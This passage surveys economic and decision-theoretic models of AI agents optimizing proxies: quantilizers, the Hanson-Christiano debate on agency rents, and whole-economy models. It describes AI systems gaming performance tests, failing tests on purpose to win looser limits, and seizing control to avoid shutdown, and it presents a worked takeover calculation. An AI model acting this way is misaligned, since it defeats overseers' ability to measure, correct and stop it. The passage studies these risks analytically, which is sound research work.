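Developers can also limit how hard a system optimizes. Goldilocks' Law, from Marklund and colleagues, supports this but doesn't determine where to stop. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more specific method called a quantilizer.

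MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the q-quantilizer. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The q-quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

This can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and no cost is negative, then

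expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The table applies this to the railway junction, again with an initial crash probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three settings equally likely.

| q | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because picking the best of n answers makes any answer at most n times as likely.

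*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that designers can use a quantilizer to approve a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. They don't have to list or measure the omitted attribute, but the base distribution must already treat it well. If the crash had a 1 in 4 chance under the base distribution, a 0.5-quantilizer would cause it half the time. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind partly because a maximizer might resist correction.

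*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on how good or bad the effects omitted from the proxy can be. If they can be very bad but never very good, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee available. If they can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because rare benefits in people's behaviour might offset rare disasters, and a quantilizer could keep the disasters and lose the benefits.

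Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using human play as the base distribution. In all three games, they got better true scores than agents that maximized a flawed proxy. They clearly beat pure imitation only in the hopping-robot game, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game covered by a theoretical guarantee.

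Designers must also choose how selective the system should be. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moved around a grid where one tile displayed a high reward but was worth nothing. A quantilizing agent earned much more true reward than an ordinary learner, which got stuck on that tile. But the best cut-off depended on how many good tiles there were, which a designer may not know.

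The protection weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten separate choices, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Choosing once among complete plans keeps that factor to at most ten, but the designer then needs a base distribution of complete plans, which is hard to get for work that nobody has done before.

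## Whether more capable agents leave their principals worse off

Quantilizers, bans and frequent inspections all limit what an agent can do, which is a disadvantage if more capable agents do more for their principals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that research on agents gives no reason to expect more capable agents to leave their principals worse off, and that Christiano's story of a society ruled by measurable goals doesn't fit that research.

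### Hanson's case

Hanson reads Christiano as predicting that principals will lose so much to increasingly capable AI agents that they end up worse off. Hanson expects losses to grow only in proportion to the value of the work. If agents do twice as much, they keep and waste about twice as much, but the principal also gets about twice as much. Suppose she loses 30 percent of the value of the work. If better agents raise that value from 100 to 1,000, she gets 700 instead of 70. She would be worse off only if her losses exceeded 93 percent of the new value.

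Economists usually model agents who reason perfectly in every situation, and they typically find modest losses for principals. Hanson lists factors that increase these losses, including hidden actions, noisy results, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate, but he does not list intelligence.

His example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that more capable advisers leave the child worse off on average, and he suspects they leave the child better off. He concedes that AI agents might be a special case, but says that those who think so need to argue for it.

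### Rents and losses

An agency rent is what an agent earns above the minimum it would accept, because the principal cannot fully observe or replace the agent. This rent is only part of what a principal can lose.

Suppose a job succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't, and hard work costs him $20. The principal sees only whether the job succeeded, and she can't make him pay her if it fails. A bonus of b dollars for success makes him work hard if 0.8b − 20 ≥ 0.4b, so b must be at least 50. With a $50 bonus, he earns $40 on average for work that costs him $20, and the $20 difference is his rent.

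If success is worth $120, the principal pays the bonus and keeps $56 on average, $20 less than if she could observe the agent's effort. If success is worth only $80, the bonus would leave her with $24, so she does better to offer none and accept $32 from an agent who makes no effort. His rent is then zero, but she still keeps $12 less than the $44 she would have if she could observe his effort.

Hanson calls this kind of shortfall agency failure. Michael Jensen and William Meckling had earlier divided agency costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances of good behaviour, and a residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still decides differently than the principal would. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this division to AI agents.

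*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examined Hanson's argument in detail. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai questioned whether poor monitoring alone produces rents, since competing agents should bid their pay down until none are left. In the example, an agent would pay up to $20 for the job when success is worth $120. A principal who charged that fee would end up with the full $76, even though she still couldn't observe his effort.

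*Providing Certainty* (2026) confirms that in standard models an agent whose pay has no lower limit earns no rent, because the principal can cut his wage by the same amount whatever the result without changing his incentives. An agent with no assets to pledge does earn a rent. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) gives the case of a legal minimum wage, which limits penalties and so forces the principal to rely on larger bonuses. In the example, competition can't remove the rent either if the agents have no money, because an agent who offered to work for a $40 bonus would have no reason to work hard.

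Carlier and Davidson withdrew an earlier claim that agents always earn rents, but they still think it plausible that AI agents would, because only nearly perfect competition would remove rents entirely. Copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker, which should increase competition. However, copies of one system might coordinate easily, which is on Hanson's list.

### Ordinary rents and a shrinking share

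Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said it did not, and that ordinary rents would gradually enrich AI systems as a group. People might grow richer too, just as China's rise makes Americans better off in absolute terms, unless the two sides came into conflict. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, and that share would shrink.

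On this account, most of the harm comes after the agent has done its job. Agency models can estimate how much an agent earns, but not what it does with the money. Carlier and Davidson note that if an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the harm to her is not an agency rent.

Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. After about 70 years the systems control half of the total, and people are nearly eight times as rich as they were. This harms people little if they want wealth for medicine or holidays, but more if they want a say in laws or a claim on scarce land, which depend on how much wealth others have.

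AI systems would also have to keep what they earn. Hanson points out that slaves' earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners, and that AI systems' earnings could likewise go to theirs. In that case the example describes a shift of influence from most people to a few owners. Carlier and Davidson add that a system that people switch off after each job cannot save anything.

Hanson replied to Christiano that the fear of losing relative wealth to machines is very old, and that a story about proxies and manipulation is plainly about agency failure. Carlier and Davidson call Hanson's reading reasonable because Christiano had written that people would get richer only "for a while".

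Christiano also responded to the example of the rich child, arguing that the child loses when the king next door hires much smarter advisers, because competition between the kingdoms then forces the child to defer to advisers on matters the child can't understand. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which better agents leave both competitors worse off.

### Actions the principal has not thought of

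Christiano's scenario unfolds gradually. Carlier and Davidson also consider an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single AI system suddenly surpasses everyone and pursues a simple goal in ways its designers never foresaw. Nearly all agency models exclude this scenario by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't show that it is unlikely.

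In an example the economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson, a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes that capturing carbon is the only way to do it. If some chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, she may have offered a reward for killing everyone. Garrett suggests that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption.

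Hanson was not persuaded. He said that conclusions also follow directly from the supply and demand model, which economists still find useful. He added that real principals are often unaware of something, so economists would have had strong reason to model unawareness if it caused a large share of real agency problems. Carlier answered that the scenario involves unawareness on a far larger scale than in ordinary life, and agreed that this departure from experience counts against the scenario.

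Carlier and Davidson describe the loss in such a scenario as an extremely high agency rent, which is a loose use of the term. In Garrett's example, the agent gains only its reward for reducing carbon dioxide. Nearly all of the loss is destroyed value, which could be enormous even if the agent earned no rent.

In some recent models, an agent can choose whether to correct a principal's ignorance. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), agents with higher costs than the principal has imagined tell her so, because otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. Agents with lower costs than she has imagined don't tell her.

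In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026), the agent chooses which actions the principal learns about. Suppose a job is worth $100 to the principal and costs the agent $30, but he convinces her that it costs $99. She pays him $99, and he keeps $69 of the $70 surplus. Even if she can check his costs, he can secure at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the largest possible surplus, and her gain can be very small.

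The principal in Deng and Li's model loses nearly all of her potential gain, but her payoff never falls below zero. This is because the agent has to deliver the results she expects, and she knows what each result is worth to her.

A principal who knows that her list of the agent's actions is incomplete can protect herself better. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting et al., 2026) presents a theorem, published by Gabriel Carroll in 2015, that paying the agent a fixed share of output gives such a principal the highest guaranteed payoff. Suppose she knows of one action that produces 100 and costs the agent 25, and she offers him half of the output. That action would earn him 25 after his costs, so he will choose another only if it earns him at least as much. His half of the output must then be at least 25, which means she also receives at least 25.

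The principal gets at least 25 however capable the agent turns out to be, but this guarantee covers only what she counts as output. If she has left out safety, an action she never thought of could raise output for both her and the agent while making the workplace deadly.

### Agents who reason better than their principals

The standard models that Hanson cites assume that both the principal and the agent reason perfectly, so they don't show what happens when the agent is much smarter than the principal. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study principals who reason better than their agents, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

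Christiano thinks most economists would treat superior intelligence as a form of superior information. Hanson replied that agency problems come only from certain information, such as what an agent knows about his own ability and effort, and that smarter agents needn't have more of it. He added that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent do exist and don't show huge extra rents.

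Computer scientists have studied much wider gaps. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) builds on work by Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali, in which a weak verifier pays a far more powerful agent for answers it can't work out itself. A simple payment rule shows how this can succeed. Suppose a principal wants to know what fraction of a million records contain an error. The agent reads them all and reports a fraction q. She checks one record at random and pays him

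1 − (z − q)²

where z is 1 if that record contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. His average pay is highest when q is the true fraction, so he reports it honestly, although she has checked only one record in a million.

This supports Hanson, since the agent's far greater ability does not harm the principal. But here the question has a definite answer, and the agent wants only to be paid. A principal could not score the answer this way if the question were whether a new drug policy was wise.

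Carlier and Davidson also warn that the results of agency models depend heavily on their details, so the modest losses in models of employees may not carry over to AI. Hanson objects that people could say this about any theory in any field. But the warning has some merit here, because changing the sign of one cross-term in Holmström and Milgrom's model turns a bonus that drives out unmeasured work into one that encourages it.

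### Agents who can take over

Most agency models assume that someone will enforce the contract. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong challenged this assumption in his reply to Hanson, citing child rulers whose agents betrayed them. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses to principals because they study places where institutions punish betrayal, and that we cannot count on institutions to restrain powerful AI agents.

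Hanson answered that political scientists, sociologists and lawyers also use agency theory, and that plenty of this research does not assume enforceable contracts. A few betrayals don't show that smarter agents are worse for their principals on average. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that cases of deposed child rulers don't show this either, unless advisers overthrow child rulers more often than adult ones.

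Carlier and Davidson give enforcement less weight than Armstrong does. They argue that if people could not hold AI systems to their agreements, people would soon notice and stop using the systems. Their argument depends on a system breaking small agreements first, so it fails for one that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

Some formal models study capable agents who threaten their principals. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, less competent subordinates are more loyal, and dictators who care more about economic performance hire more competent ones and lose power sooner. Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model of autocracy in which the agent can try to become the principal. These models support Armstrong's claim that ability can make an agent more dangerous. But a dictator who understands the risk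 hires a competent subordinate only if the better performance is worth the risk, so he still expects to gain.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an AI system that is strong enough to take over. In each period, the system can seize control at a cost C. If it doesn't, people shut it down with probability p. Suppose it earns 1 per period and values each period at 99 percent of the one before. If p is 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50 to the system and permanent control about 100, so it takes over if C is less than about 50. Takeovers always succeed in this model, so it can't be used to work out how capable a system must be before it faces this choice.

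### Why the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute depends on what the principal knows. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on Hanson's post that a rational principal always does at least as well as she would by keeping full control. That holds for Holmström and Milgrom's principal, who knows what her contract omits, but not for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, who can't list everything she values.

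In the 100-hour example, which starts at (20, 80), a weak agent that can move only 30 hours from y to x stops at the best split. A stronger agent moves all 80, which leaves the principal worse off than at the start and nearly 30 percent below the best possible result. If she knew she had omitted y, she could tell the stronger agent to stop at the best split, and its greater ability would do her no harm.

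Hanson is therefore right that an agent's ability alone does not cause the principal's loss. His argument is least reassuring when designers don't know what their objective omits or can't stop the system once they find out. Agency theory can't show how common those cases will be.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model a principal who is uncertain about the agent's values as well as its ability. They find that she should trust it with every possible decision only if its values match hers almost perfectly. For a limited range of decisions, better judgment can make up for considerable misalignment. A capable agent also has options that she lacks, including harmful ones. Suppose a decision is worth 10 to her on average if she makes it herself. If the agent makes it, the decision is usually worth 30, but in some fraction of cases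 the agent finds an action that is worth −1,000 to her. Delegating is worthwhile only if that fraction is below about 2 percent.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), whether more capable AI systems leave people worse off also depends on whether those systems are more or less biased. People set a cap on what a system may do, such as a spending limit, and more biased systems need tighter caps. If bias falls as capability rises, testing a system first can help people choose its cap. If bias rises with capability, testing works no better than giving every system the same cap, presumably because a capable system would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap.

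## Models of a whole economy run by proxy-optimizing AI

A spending cap or a test applies to one AI system at a time. When thousands of firms use such systems, each system's choices also affect prices, rivals' profits and the risks all firms share. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns a single robot in a world without trade, so it doesn't show what would happen in an economy.

### How a price can restore an omitted attribute

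Suppose people in the 100-hour example buy x and y from competing firms, and the price of each good equals what one more unit adds to true utility. At (80, 20), a unit of x sells for about 0.056 and a unit of y for about 0.112. Firms that care only about revenue will move hours from x to y until the two prices are equal at (50, 50), which is also the best split.

This works only if firms can charge for y. If buyers can't tell how much y they are getting, or if y benefits people who buy nothing, the price of y stays at zero however scarce it becomes, and the firms end up at (100, 0). A firm that still reserves 20 of every 100 hours for y then earns 20 percent less than its rivals.

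Prices also do little to reduce shared risks. If each firm's AI system adds slightly to the chance of a disaster that would hit every firm, no firm can reduce that chance much by restraining its own system.

### An agent that values profit and a test score

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy with both prices and a shared risk. Each firm owns AI capacity A. Its AI agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task, such as gaming a performance test. The owner then hires L workers and produces

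y = zL^ℓ a^γ

where z is productivity, and ℓ and γ show how strongly output responds to labour and to useful AI work. Finally, with probability q, a common loss destroys part of everyone's output and leaves a fraction ρ.

The agent chooses b to maximize

J = m(X)Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit, and the second term is the proxy score. The agent gives the score a weight of ψ, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. X is the total diversion by all firms, and m(X) = 1 − q + ρq is the share of profit that the agent expects its firm to keep. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity.

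If the agent diverts anything, it stops where

m(X)Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work, and the right side is the gain in score from one more unit of diversion.

When agents throughout the economy divert more, employees have less useful AI to work with. Firms then want fewer workers, and since the number of workers is fixed, wages fall until everyone has a job. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. With ℓ at 0.4 and γ at 0.2, halving useful capacity everywhere lowers wages by 13 percent and raises the marginal profit from useful work by 74 percent. If wages stayed the same, scarcity would still raise it by 59 percent, so falling wages account for only a modest part of the reason to divert less.

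The agent never diverts all its capacity, because the marginal profit from useful capacity rises without limit as that capacity approaches zero. If the agent placed no value on profit, it would divert all its capacity, whatever happened to wages.

Diversion also raises the probability of the common loss, q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. An agent might damage systems outside its own firm, or a failure might spread through software that many firms use. Pinter cites research that found network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals after one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

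The model assumes that a common loss reduces profits but not the agent's score, because an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if its firm is ruined next month. When an agent expects more diversion from others, it expects its firm to keep less profit, so the score becomes more attractive by comparison. This effect would disappear if the loss reduced the score in the same proportion as profit.

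### Good and bad outcomes in the same economy

Falling wages and rising risk have opposite effects on the agent, so the same economy can have more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which every agent's expectations about the others are correct. In Pinter's example, A is 1, b₀ is 0.1, ψ is 0.023, ξ is 5 and a common loss destroys 99 percent of output. The table shows the three equilibria, with output measured as a share of what the economy could produce without diversion.

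| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Output people keep on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 16% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

With 87 percent of capacity diverted, useful AI is so scarce that another unit would add about five times as much profit as it would with 3 percent diverted. Agents still don't supply it, because they expect their firms to keep only about 2 percent of any profit. The equilibrium at 35 percent is unstable, because small errors in agents' expectations would grow if agents kept basing those expectations on the latest level of diversion. The model does not determine whether the equilibrium at 3 percent or the one at 87 percent would occur.

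Nearly all the harm in this example comes from the common loss, because even 87 percent diversion reduces output by only a third before the loss. If the loss destroyed half of output instead of 99 percent and nothing else changed, Pinter's Proposition 1 would guarantee a single equilibrium.

Misaligned agents don't necessarily misbehave. When ψ is 0.020 or less, there is an equilibrium in which nobody diverts anything, because the score isn't worth the lost profit. As ψ rises from 0.020 to about 0.027, diversion in the best equilibrium grows gradually to about 15 percent. Just beyond that point, the only remaining equilibrium has about 90 percent diversion, so a small change in the agents' goals could greatly increase diversion.

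### Estimates supplied by AI models

Pinter looked for plausible values by asking four AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to assess a hypothetical British economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. Each AI model gave three sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert 1 to 6.5 percent of capacity if there were no common risk. The estimated chance of a common loss was 0.5 to 2.5 percent if agents diverted 10 percent, and the estimated share of income that people would keep after such a loss was 80 to 90 percent.

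Each of the twelve sets of central estimates produces a single equilibrium, with 1.0 to 6.6 percent diversion and a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common loss. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These figures are AI models' guesses about systems like themselves, not measurements from real firms. Pinter notes that low diversion was largely an input to the exercise, supplied by the models. Their answers also differed on what counted as diversion. The more pessimistic answers give very different results. Two of their 36 scenarios imply common-loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent, and one combination Pinter assembled from a single response's ranges has three equilibria.

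### Too much investment, or too little

Owners decide how much AI capacity to install before their agents use it. Each owner foresees how much her own agent will divert but treats wages and the risk of a shared loss as fixed, because one firm is too small to change them. When all firms expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more than the owners expected. The extra diversion makes a shared loss more likely, which further reduces the agents' incentive to earn profit.

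For a one-sector economy, Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off if some diversion occurs and the feedback from risk is not too strong. In his example, owners install one unit of capacity, while the best level is about 0.86. At one unit, the marginal cost of capacity is 0.200 and its marginal benefit to people is 0.141, in the same units of welfare.

In an economy with two sectors, the market can install too little AI in one of them. In Pinter's example, a final product combines software and devices, and agents divert 61 percent of capacity in software but only 0.25 percent in devices. More AI in device production makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, so software agents return some capacity to useful work. An extra unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, whereas an extra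 unit of software capacity raises it by 0.634. People would therefore benefit from slightly more AI in devices and slightly less in software.

Expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of 27 variations of the agents' proxy weights, although it reduced diversion in only 14. Where welfare rose without a fall in diversion, the gain in production outweighed the extra risk. The exception disappears if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other, because scarcity then no longer makes software expensive enough.

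In the main example, a tax on software capacity raises welfare, but a tax on device capacity lowers it. Taxing both at about 10 percent of the average marginal installation cost would benefit people as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption. A regulator would need to know a good deal about both sectors for a very small gain.

Automation can reduce diversion even as it lowers wages. In Pinter's model, cutting the share of tasks that require labour from 65 to 55 percent, with installed capacity fixed, lowers wages by 11 percent and reduces diversion from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity. Diversion falls because useful AI work pays more when AI can replace people in more tasks. If firms respond by installing more AI, the extra capacity could cancel this reduction.

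### Verification and common control

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ. When every firm does this, useful production expands and wages rise, so useful work becomes less profitable and some diversion returns. Owners ignore this effect, and without a common risk they would buy slightly too much verification. With a common risk, verification also protects other firms, so owners may buy too much or too little.

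Moving money from AI capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output holds steady while diversion falls. The lower risk of a common loss then encourages more useful work.

Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the AI systems of many firms. Unlike the agent in common agency theory, it doesn't choose between competing offers from its clients. It knows that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion cheaper. It also knows that diversion endangers all its clients' profits. If the common risk is fixed, only the effect on wages remains, and a controller serving a share α of firms acts like a small agent with a proxy weight of

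ψ / (1 − ℓα)

With ℓ at 0.6, a controller of every firm would behave as if its proxy weight were 2.5 times as large. When risk responds to diversion, the wage effect in Pinter's formula is still stronger than the concern for clients' profits at all twelve of the AI models' central estimates, so common control would increase diversion. In the example where a loss destroys 99 percent of output, the concern for clients' profits is stronger at the low-diversion equilibrium, so common control would reduce diversion there.

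### What profit leaves out

The objective of Pinter's agent includes profit, which is all its owner values, and a score that is worthless to her. It therefore has the wrong weights but omits nothing she cares about. Wages can influence the agent only because its objective includes profit.

Profit itself may leave out things that other people value. Suppose an agent could also use capacity to protect customers' private data, but customers can't tell how well it does so. Data protection would then raise neither profit nor the score, and an agent with Pinter's objective would use no capacity for it. If training had given the agent some concern for privacy, falling wages would discourage it from acting on that concern, just as they discourage gaming tests, because useful work would earn more.

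The markets in this model price labour, goods and AI capacity. Investors allow for the chance of a common loss when they value a firm, but no firm pays for increasing that chance. Welfare depends only on total human consumption, so the model also leaves out how that consumption is divided among people.

### Work that people cannot afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* concerns failures that may stay hidden for years, unlike Pinter's diversion, which reduces profit at once. It compares two costs for each task:

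cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors appear / expert's experience

More computing power and data make automation cheaper. The cost of verification depends on people and on how soon mistakes show. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. More experienced experts don't always reduce the cost. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification costs 50 percent more.

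In the paper's model, firms automate a task when an agent is cheaper than a person, and they can afford to check it when checking costs less than they have budgeted. The paper defines the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can be zero even when many automated tasks go unchecked. For example, if agents can cheaply do 60 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 60 percent, but only 20 percent of tasks fall in both groups, then 40 percent are automated and unchecked.

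The amount of harmful output is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is now the amount of AI labour, s is the share that people can verify and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions. With 100 units of AI labour, s at 0.7 and τ at 0.9, 3 units are harmful. If AI labour grows to 1,000 units and s falls to 0.4, the harmful part grows to 60 units. This output passes its tests and counts towards GDP, but it uses up resources without giving people what they wanted.

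A firm may knowingly accept such work. Suppose checking a task costs $50, and unchecked work has a 1 percent chance of a failure that would cost the firm $1,000 and other people $20,000. The firm's expected loss from not checking is $10, which is less than the cost of the check, so it doesn't check, even though the total expected loss, including other people's, is $210. Market prices reflect the agent's measured output and the firm's own losses, but not the losses of others. The paper recommends liability rules that would make firms pay for those losses.

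Markets may also fail to price training. Beginners learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks, and a firm that automates those tasks doesn't bear the cost of the economy's later shortage of experts. The paper cites Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment fell 16 percent in relative terms among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that verification will become highly paid, but its core model takes wages and verification budgets as given. The model therefore can't show to what extent higher pay would draw more people into verification and narrow the gap.

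### An economy with one AI planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens after an AI system takes over the main economic decisions. In their account, competition helps cause the takeover, because firms that keep slower human decision makers lose to firms that don't. Afterwards, a single AI planner divides output between consumption and investment, and the model has no market prices.

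Their too-narrow proxy comes directly from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. People need two kinds of goods, C₁ and C₂, but the AI system values only C₁. Capital grows at the rate

Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

where Y is output, K is capital and δ is the rate at which it wears out. C₂ is an omitted attribute that uses up resources, so the system cuts it to its minimum. If C₂ is fresh water or oxygen, everyone dies. If no technology can yet produce C₁ without C₂, people survive until the system discovers one.

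Growiec and Prettner write total consumption as C₁ + C₂. If people cared only about this sum, they would lose nothing when the system replaced C₂ with C₁. The disaster follows from the separate assumption that people can't live without C₂.

In a market, a shortage of fresh water would raise its price, and firms would try to supply more. This wouldn't happen with breathable air, because nobody owns it. Prices also don't reflect the thirst of someone who has no money.

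With a too-wide proxy, the AI system values ordinary goods but also something lethal, such as a new addictive drug or a bacterium that helps to produce energy but kills people. Market prices can contain the same mistake. People pay for addictive drugs, so a system guided by sales would count them as a benefit. The price of energy would reflect what its buyers gain from it but leave out the deaths that the bacterium causes, unless the law made producers pay for them.

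In another scenario, economic growth gradually raises the risk of extinction through pollution, weapons or the loss of human purpose. People who noticed this could spend more on safety, but an AI system with fixed goals might not. In one version, the yearly risk is ε log C, where C is consumption. If ε is 0.001 and consumption starts at 1, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 98 percent when consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, and about 80 percent when it grows by 20 percent.

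All these scenarios assume that people can no longer correct or replace the AI system. Growiec and Prettner defend this assumption by reasoning about how AI systems would behave, but their model does not test it. If the assumption holds, Hanson's argument that ability alone doesn't make agents worse for their principals is little reassurance.

### Purchases as votes

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, also imagines production without human workers or managers, but uses market prices to decide what the economy should produce. Its objective is the total value of what people consume:

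p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the amount of good i and pᵢ is the price at which people buy exactly that amount. McAllester compares purchases to votes on what the economy should make.

The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich showed how separate producers can pursue such an objective. In McAllester's version of the theorem, a production plan is optimal if no small change would increase the value of consumption at current prices. A plan is optimal exactly when the goods used only in production can be given prices, called shadow prices, at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. A central planner and a group of competing, profit-seeking agents therefore seek the same plan.

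Suppose an acre of land can produce either two loaves of bread or one bottle of wine. If bread sells for $2.50 and wine for $5, the shadow price of land is $5 an acre, and both uses break even. If the price of bread rises to $3, using land for bread earns a profit of $1 an acre, so agents move land from wine to bread until the profit disappears.

Now suppose each acre used for bread does $2 of damage to a river that nobody owns. At the original prices, an acre of bread is worth only $3 to society, while an acre of wine is worth $5. The plan still counts as optimal because the river has no price. Splitting the work among competing agents doesn't correct the omission, because the theorem guarantees only that they pursue the objective they have. A charge of $2 an acre on bread would correct it, but someone would first have to notice and measure the damage.

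Votes cast through purchases also depend on income. In a fully automated economy nobody would earn a wage, so people could pay for purchases only from their property or public payments. McAllester acknowledges that rich people would have more influence and that sick people have different needs. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone received the same basic income, but he sets fairness aside in the model. Even with equal incomes, future generations would have no votes, because they can't buy anything yet.

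McAllester leaves open whether an AI system that pursued this objective could become misaligned as the economy changed. For example, the system could learn to influence prices. Suppose a good costs nothing to make and sells for 10 − x dollars when x units are available. People would be best off with 10 units, but the value of sales is highest at 5. McAllester's condition avoids this by holding prices fixed when judging a small change. A system that took account of its own effect on prices, as Pinter's common controller does with wages, would have a reason to withhold goods. It could also raise the value of sales by persuading people to want whatever it could produce most cheaply.
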